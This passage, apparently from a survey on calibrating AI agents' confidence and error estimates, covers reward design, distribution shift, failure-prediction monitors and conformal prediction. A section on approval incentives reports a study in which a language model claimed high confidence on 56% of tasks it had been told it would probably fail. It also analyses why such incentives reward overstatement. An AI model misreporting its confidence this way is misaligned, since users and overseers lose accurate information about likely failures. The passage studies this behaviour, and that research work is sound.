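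To find out what else the agent had learned, Hathidara separated three possible reasons for higher confidence on successful attempts: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. The table shows AUROC early in an attempt, when the number of steps taken does little to predict success.

| Comparison | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
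| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agent became better at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not measurably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but that comparison is imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, Hathidara found an improvement within tasks. The AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

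An agent that learns a task is hard may lower its forecast for every action by a similar amount. The lower forecasts help it decide whether to attempt the task or ask for help, but they don't show which action is best.

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs in three environments, including WebShop, a simulated online store. The table compares the AUROC of the agents' confidence with that of a forecast based only on step number and output length.

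| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The simple forecast did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments, but the last column shows that the agent had learned something beyond its position in the run.

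In WebShop, the form of the reward made little difference to how well the forecasts were ranked. Six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, including one based on absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, so these results don't show that an improper reward would produce calibrated forecasts.

### When another reward depends on confidence

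A proper scoring rule favors reporting the true probability only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated figure. Two of Hathidara's four versions in ALFWorld added a small bonus, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0% and 100%. When this bonus is added to the plain Brier reward, the best report for a true probability p becomes (p + 0.2)/1.4. For a step with a 5.7% chance of success, the best report is therefore 18%. This may help explain why the two versions with this bonus had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.115, while the two with a different bonus had about 0.054.

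Approval can create a much stronger incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose developers use RLCR's reward but give credit for a correct answer only if the agent states at least 80% confidence, because a supervisor rejects anything lower. An agent with a 60% chance of being right that states 80% gains 0.6 on average from approval and loses only (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for overstating its confidence. If p is the agent's chance of being right, overstating raises its expected reward whenever p exceeds (0.8 − p)², which is true for any p between about 28% and 80%.

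Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyze this conflict in general. They prove that no agent can always choose the most valuable action, state its exact chance of success and win approval every time, under two main assumptions:

- Approval depends on stated confidence.
- The most valuable action sometimes has a true chance of success below the approval threshold.

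The conflict follows almost directly, because a supervisor will reject an accurate report if the probability it gives is below the threshold. The proof also requires every stated probability to equal the true chance for that action, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. The earlier forecaster who gave every task an 80% chance was calibrated in the ordinary sense and would pass a 75% threshold every time.

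An agent could also report truthfully and accept the rejections. To predict that it will overstate its confidence, we must also assume that approval increases its reward. In the simplest case, the agent knows its true chance p. If approval is worth a relative to the weight on calibration, and the approval threshold is t, overstating increases the agent's expected reward when a > (t − p)².

RLCR and Hathidara's training don't meet this assumption, because their rewards don't depend on approval. Most agents have some tasks they are likely to fail, so the assumption about low chances of success usually holds. The incentive would appear if developers continued training an agent on real work where rejected plans received no reward. It could also appear without a formal threshold if the people rating the agent's responses prefer confident ones.

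A supervisor who knows a can allow for the overstatement by raising the approval threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) notes that the right threshold can screen agents exactly as if their reports were truthful. Suppose the supervisor wants to approve plans with at least a 70% chance of success, and a is 0.01 for every plan. Agents will then overstate by up to 10 points, so the supervisor can set the threshold at 80%. The approvals will be correct, but agents will report 80% for every plan with a chance between 70% and 80%, and anyone who uses the report as a value estimate will overrate the plan.

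This fails when the reward for approval is too large. With RLCR's weights, an agent with a 40% chance of being correct would gain by claiming 100%, so no approval threshold would work.

### Overstatement without further training

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether a language model overstates its confidence when it has a reason to. In the game, the model earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it then fails. The user sees the result and may trust the model less after a failure. In one version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

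In another version, the model had to judge its own chances on math questions. Outside the game, its average confidence was 9.6 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game, this gap doubled to 19.2 points, and the difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. A user can correct for a constant overstatement but can't recover the lost information about which answers were wrong. In a simulation based on the version with known chances, Arghal and colleagues estimated that 71% of the harm to users came from the loss of information that they couldn't recover by being more skeptical.

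The results show that a model with accurate information about its chances may still misreport them. The rules of the game created the incentive to do so, however, so ordinary training may not produce the same behavior.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic report confidence, with a reward that depends only on accuracy. A probe could serve as the critic, as long as developers don't also reward the agent for raising the probe's prediction. The critic would have no incentive to exaggerate, but the share of tasks it wrongly approves still grows roughly in proportion to the typical size of its errors.

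## Do error estimates hold up in unfamiliar situations?

Probes, trained forecasts and corrected intervals all estimate the size of an agent's errors from past cases with known outcomes. If a new case is unlike those past cases (off-distribution), both the agent's value estimate and the error estimate can be wrong.

Suppose an agent has valued hundreds of domestic suppliers with an error variance of 1, the prior mean is 0, and τ² is 4. It now values a foreign supplier at 10 and, using the familiar error variance, shrinks this to 8. If its errors about foreign suppliers have a variance of 36, it should shrink the estimate to 1. The correct estimate would change again if the prior mean or τ² were different for foreign suppliers.

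### How situations become unfamiliar

Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, the agent meets foreign suppliers instead of domestic ones, but the relationship between a supplier's features and its performance stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

In concept shift, the relation between action and outcome changes. For example, after a new tariff, a supplier that used to save the company money can start costing it money, even if the supplier's price list stays the same.

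An agent can also cause a shift by searching for highly rated actions. Suppose it compares 1,000 actions that are all worth 0. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 990 familiar actions and 5 for the other 10, which are unlike anything in its data. In a random sample of these actions, the average error variance would be about 1.24. But the highest estimate belongs to one of the 10 unfamiliar actions about 95% of the time, and it is too high by about 7.7 on average.

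### Image classifiers on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard early test of error estimates under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They compared several ways of producing probabilities. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on ordinary images, before converting them to probabilities. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. Their ensembles averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

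The table shows the ECE over all the corrupted sets. A quarter of the sets had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small images), median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet (photos), median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
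| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as image corruption increased, but ensembles deteriorated least. Good calibration on ordinary images usually did not predict good calibration on corrupted ones. The methods had similarly low errors under slight corruption, and their errors diverged only as the corruption became severe.

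Ensembles were not always better calibrated than a single network. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input categories in a test on online advertising, the median ECE was 0.100 for ensembles and 0.097 for a single network. Temperature scaling raised the single network's ECE to 0.113, so the correction learned from familiar data made its calibration worse.

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) suggests that such failures occur because unfamiliar data are usually harder. The network makes more mistakes on them and needs a different correction from the one that suited easier data. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), for example, corrupting the images reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 70%. With temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.003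 on the clean images and 0.107 on the corrupted ones.

### What later image studies changed

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that the calibration of some newer designs declined only slowly under shift. The designs best calibrated on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. These findings are compatible with the earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods of improving calibration rather than network designs.

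The advantage of ensembles may come from their accuracy rather than from disagreement among their members. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that one larger network could match an ensemble's benefits under distribution shift, and that diversity among the ensemble's members contributed little to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. Ovadia and colleagues had seen no such benefit from networks with twice as many filters, so a larger network doesn't always help.

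Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some current image models are underconfident on familiar images and become better calibrated under shift. Their accuracy falls more than their confidence does, which partly offsets the underconfidence. Suppose a network's average confidence on familiar images is 75% and its accuracy is 85%. On corrupted images both are 65%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. A correction that adds 10 points of confidence to fix the error on familiar images would make the network 10 points overconfident on corrupted ones.

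Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced one current model's expected calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. For another model, it raised the error by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most severe levels of image corruption, compared with no correction. The pattern across model generations also did not hold for medical images, where an older type of network was consistently better calibrated.

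Agreement among models can remain useful when their probabilities are badly calibrated. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement predicted performance on one unfamiliar set of images with a rank correlation of 0.979. On another set, where calibration was much better, the correlation was 0.926. But a correct ranking by overall performance doesn't show how large the error is in any single case.

### Does a language model's self-knowledge carry over?

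In 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*) trained a 52-billion-parameter language model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. They trained one version only on trivia questions and another on trivia, arithmetic, programming and predicting missing words. Neither version was trained on the grade-school math problems in the last row.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on all four |
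|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school math | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor. On missing-word questions, its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. A version trained on more subjects did better, even on math problems that neither version was trained on.

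The skill that carried over may have been mostly recognizing which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues trained two smaller models on different text and looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average forecast of its own chance of answering correctly was 46% to 48% for the questions that only it got right, and 41% for those that only the other got right.

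Probes also carry over to only some subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia and applied them to questions about cities, notable people, Olympic medals and simple sums. The probes ranked these questions better than the models' stated confidence did, and better than a classifier that saw only the text of the question. That classifier had been slightly better on trivia, so a test on trivia alone would have favored the method that did worse on the new subjects. On grade-school math problems the probes were close to chance, and adding more trivia questions to the training data didn't help.

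Training a model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem either. RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, gave an ECE of 0.03 on questions like those used in training but an average of 0.21 across six other datasets, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. Damani and colleagues add that calibration varied considerably between the unfamiliar datasets, so an agent couldn't correct for the difference by widening its error estimate by a fixed amount. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLCR was better calibrated than a rival training method on familiar questions, but not on unfamiliar ones.

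In several of these tests, the ranking of cases held up better than the probabilities themselves. An accurate ranking is enough for an agent choosing among equally unfamiliar options. But an agent that overestimates every unfamiliar plan's chance of success by 30 points would rate a 50% plan at 80% and choose it over a familiar plan that it correctly rates at 70%.

### Changing the programming language or the type of task

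Campos, Klassert and Ulges (November 2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had models write programs and judge whether each one was correct. They then compared how well two probes predicted which of these judgments were right. One was an ordinary probe, and the other read only a small part of the activations. They found this part by copying it from one case to another and checking that the model's judgment changed to match.

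The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B. "Same" means the researchers fitted the probe on the kind of task in that row, and "other" means they fitted it elsewhere.

| Tested on | Probe, same | Probe, other | Restricted probe, same | Restricted probe, other | Word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another programming language (average) | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.643 |
| Programming puzzles | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.669 |
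| Practical tasks that use code libraries | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.552 |

The ordinary probe was of little use after a change of task type. The probability the model gave its own judgment did better on both types of task. Almost nothing in that estimate is fitted to old data, so it could lose little accuracy, but it was a weak signal to begin with. The restricted probe held up best in a new language, but it had no such advantage with a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

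Much of each predictor's performance came from recognizing difficult problems, as it did for the agents trained to forecast their own success. Among programs written for the same problem, the AUROC in an unfamiliar language was only about 0.62 for all the methods trained on Qwen3-Coder.

### A calibrator for whole agent runs

An error estimate for an agent has to cover a run of many steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) describes a method for this. It takes the probabilities the agent gave to its own words throughout a run and reduces them to 48 numbers, including measures of how confidence changes between steps and how steady it is within a step. A weighted sum of these numbers predicts whether the run succeeded.

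Zhang and colleagues fitted this calibrator on one set of tasks and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares its results with those of a calibrator fitted directly on the test tasks, using the version that selects the most useful of the 48 numbers.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, fitted directly | ECE, transferred | AUROC, fitted directly | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
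| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (advanced science) | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | MATH500 (math) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE (expert questions) | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA (short answers) | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| Seven datasets together | GAIA (planning and tool use) | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

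On HLE, the transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as the direct one, but its probabilities were off by about 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different form of the questions, since MMLU-Pro is multiple choice. HLE's difficulty is another likely cause. The direct calibrator had a Brier score of only 0.090 despite its weak ranking, which suggests that the agent got about a tenth of the HLE questions right. A calibrator trained on easier questions would then predict far too many successes.

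The calibrator fitted on seven datasets had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on GAIA than the one fitted on GAIA itself, and Zhang and colleagues see this as a step toward a general tool for all agents. However, its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%, while the calibrator fitted on GAIA scored 0.233. Fitting on varied tasks kept the probabilities at a reasonable level but did little to help the agent predict which runs would fail.

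### When the agent changes

Developers often replace the model inside an agent, which can make an old error estimate unreliable even if the tasks stay the same. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a program that monitors a coding agent and predicts whether it will succeed. Cao trained the program on runs from nine models and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten models on the same 500 tasks.

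Most differences between models were small, but the program typically overstated the chance of success by 14 points for GPT-5-mini and the chance of failure by 11 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training models and the tasks. Results on a second benchmark did not confirm them, partly because the program's estimates there were never high enough to predict a success. Small average errors may therefore hide a large one for the agent a developer wants to use.

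Other tests of failure prediction range from good transfer to none:

| Predictor | Familiar runs, AUROC | Unfamiliar runs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in a coding agent's steps | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| Released monitor, first thirty steps | not reported | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Robot monitor, from controller π0.5 to controller ACT | not reported | 0.94 |
| Robot monitor, from ACT to π0.5 | not reported | 0.56 |

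The first row comes from *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which trained the predictor on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. The second comes from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). That paper also found that, among attempts at the same task, failures were harder to predict for more capable agents. After ten steps, the AUROC was 0.636 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.569 for one with 405 billion. A method that works on today's agents may therefore work less well on more capable future agents.

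The robot results are from *Foresight* (2026), which explains why direction matters. A monitor trained only on ACT may have had no examples of a robot recovering from a mistake, so it can misclassify a recovery as a failure.

Training can change an agent in the same way. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate model learned to judge an agent's answers. It still worked when moved between stages of the agent's training, with an AUROC of 0.869 to 0.893 and an ECE of 0.092 to 0.119. The results were less consistent for agents in the later stages of RLCR training, probably because RLCR adds reasoning about confidence, which changes the activations that the separate model reads.

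### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming that errors are normally distributed. Hobor and colleagues used a form of it to widen language models' intervals. Suppose an agent has 100 past value estimates and knows the true value in each case. To get a range that covers the next true value at least 95% of the time, it takes three steps:

1. It calculates the size of each past error, ignoring the sign.
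2. It sorts the errors and takes the 96th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 12.
3. It adds and subtracts the threshold from each new estimate. If it values an action at 40, its range is 28 to 52.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new error among the 100 old ones. If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. It therefore has a 96/101 (95.05%) chance of being among the 96 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the threshold. Using the 95th smallest error as the threshold would give 94.06%, which is slightly too low.

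The argument treats every rank as equally likely, which requires new cases to resemble old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 101 cases would not change their joint probability. If errors about foreign suppliers are typically larger, a foreign supplier's error is more likely to rank near the top, and the range will miss the true value too often.

Even when cases are exchangeable, coverage is guaranteed only on average across them. If the ranges always contain the true value in nine tenths of cases and contain it half the time in the rest, overall coverage is 95%. Coverage will be much lower for an agent that mostly chooses actions from that last tenth.

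### Why an agent's actions break the guarantee

Choosing the action with the highest estimate breaks the condition even if every action is of a familiar kind. Because of the optimizer's curse, the chosen action's error no longer has an equal chance of taking every rank. Suppose all the actions are worth 0 and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. A range of 1.96 on either side of the estimate covers the true value of a random action 95% of the time, but the coverage falls to 78% for the highest-rated of ten actions and 8% for the highest-rated of 100.

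Taking actions in sequence adds another problem, because each action affects the situations the agent meets next, and one false belief can distort many estimates in a row. Later cases then depend on earlier ones, so they can't be treated as if they came in random order. The agent could treat each whole task as one case, but this would work only if new tasks resembled old ones and the agent kept choosing actions in the same way.

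Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for some shifts. Suppose 80 of the agent's 100 past suppliers were domestic and 20 were foreign, but half of its new ones are foreign. Each past foreign case should then count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each domestic case 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The agent adds the new case's weight to the total and sets its threshold at the smallest past error for which errors up to that size make up at least 95% of that total. If the largest past errors all concern foreign suppliers, the threshold rises from the fifth-largest error to the second-largest.

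To set these weights, the agent has to know how much more or less common each kind of case has become. It must also assume that its errors about each kind are as large as before, so the weights can't correct for a new tariff that changes the size of those errors. If its past data include no foreign suppliers, it has nothing to weight, and the only range with a guarantee is infinitely wide. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action may often be in this position, because it can choose actions that never appear in its past data.

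### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its system, KnowNo, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next action. The robot acts if only one action is plausible and asks a person if several are.

Past cases determine what counts as plausible. Suppose the robot has 100 earlier situations in which people identified the right action. For each one, it subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave the right action, and it takes the 96th smallest result as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

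Now someone asks for a cup, and the model gives 55% to the red cup, 40% to the blue cup and 5% to a spoon. The robot keeps both cups on its list and asks which one the person wants. If the model gave 90% to the red cup and 7% to the blue one, the robot would bring the red cup without asking. If new situations resemble the old ones, the right action is on the robot's list at least 95% of the time.

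In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success rates users specified and needed 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee depends on people answering the robot's questions correctly, and it doesn't cover mistakes in seeing the objects or carrying out the movement.

KnowNo controls how often the robot leaves out the right action, but not how bad the alternative is. Bringing the wrong cup and knocking over a pan of boiling water each count as one failure. The calculation doesn't include the size of the error in an action's value, which shrinkage requires.

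### Can an agent notice that a case is new?

An agent that can't trust its error estimate in a new situation could at least try to recognize that the situation is new. Low confidence alone is not a reliable sign of this. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images that weren't digits, most methods gave confident answers, which were necessarily all wrong. In another test, they mixed ten familiar kinds of bacteria with 60 that the networks had never seen. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

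A separate detector could compare each case with past ones, but unusual cases are not always the ones with large errors. Zhang and colleagues mapped the runs by their 48 numbers and found that HLE was close to MMLU-Pro, yet moving the calibrator between them gave the worst result in the table. On StrategyQA, a different kind of task, the same calibrator did better than one fitted directly. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked on simple sums but failed on grade-school math problems, though both are unlike trivia.

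When an alarm flags a supplier as unusual, the agent has a reason to use a larger error variance, but it can't tell from the alarm alone how much larger the variance should be or how far to shrink its estimate.

Some changes don't appear in the input. If a tariff takes effect and nobody tells the agent, a supplier's offer will look the same as it did the month before. A detector that examines only the offer can't register the change, so the agent will learn of it only from the bills.

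New outcomes can help correct an error estimate, sometimes quickly. *Automata from Agent Traces* suggests that 16 to 160 runs with known results could be enough to set up its failure predictor for a new agent. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from probes trained on as few as 160 questions. An agent that answers questions or fixes software can collect that many outcomes in an afternoon. An agent that signs ten supply contracts a year would need 16 years to collect 160 outcomes, and the tariff might change again during that time.
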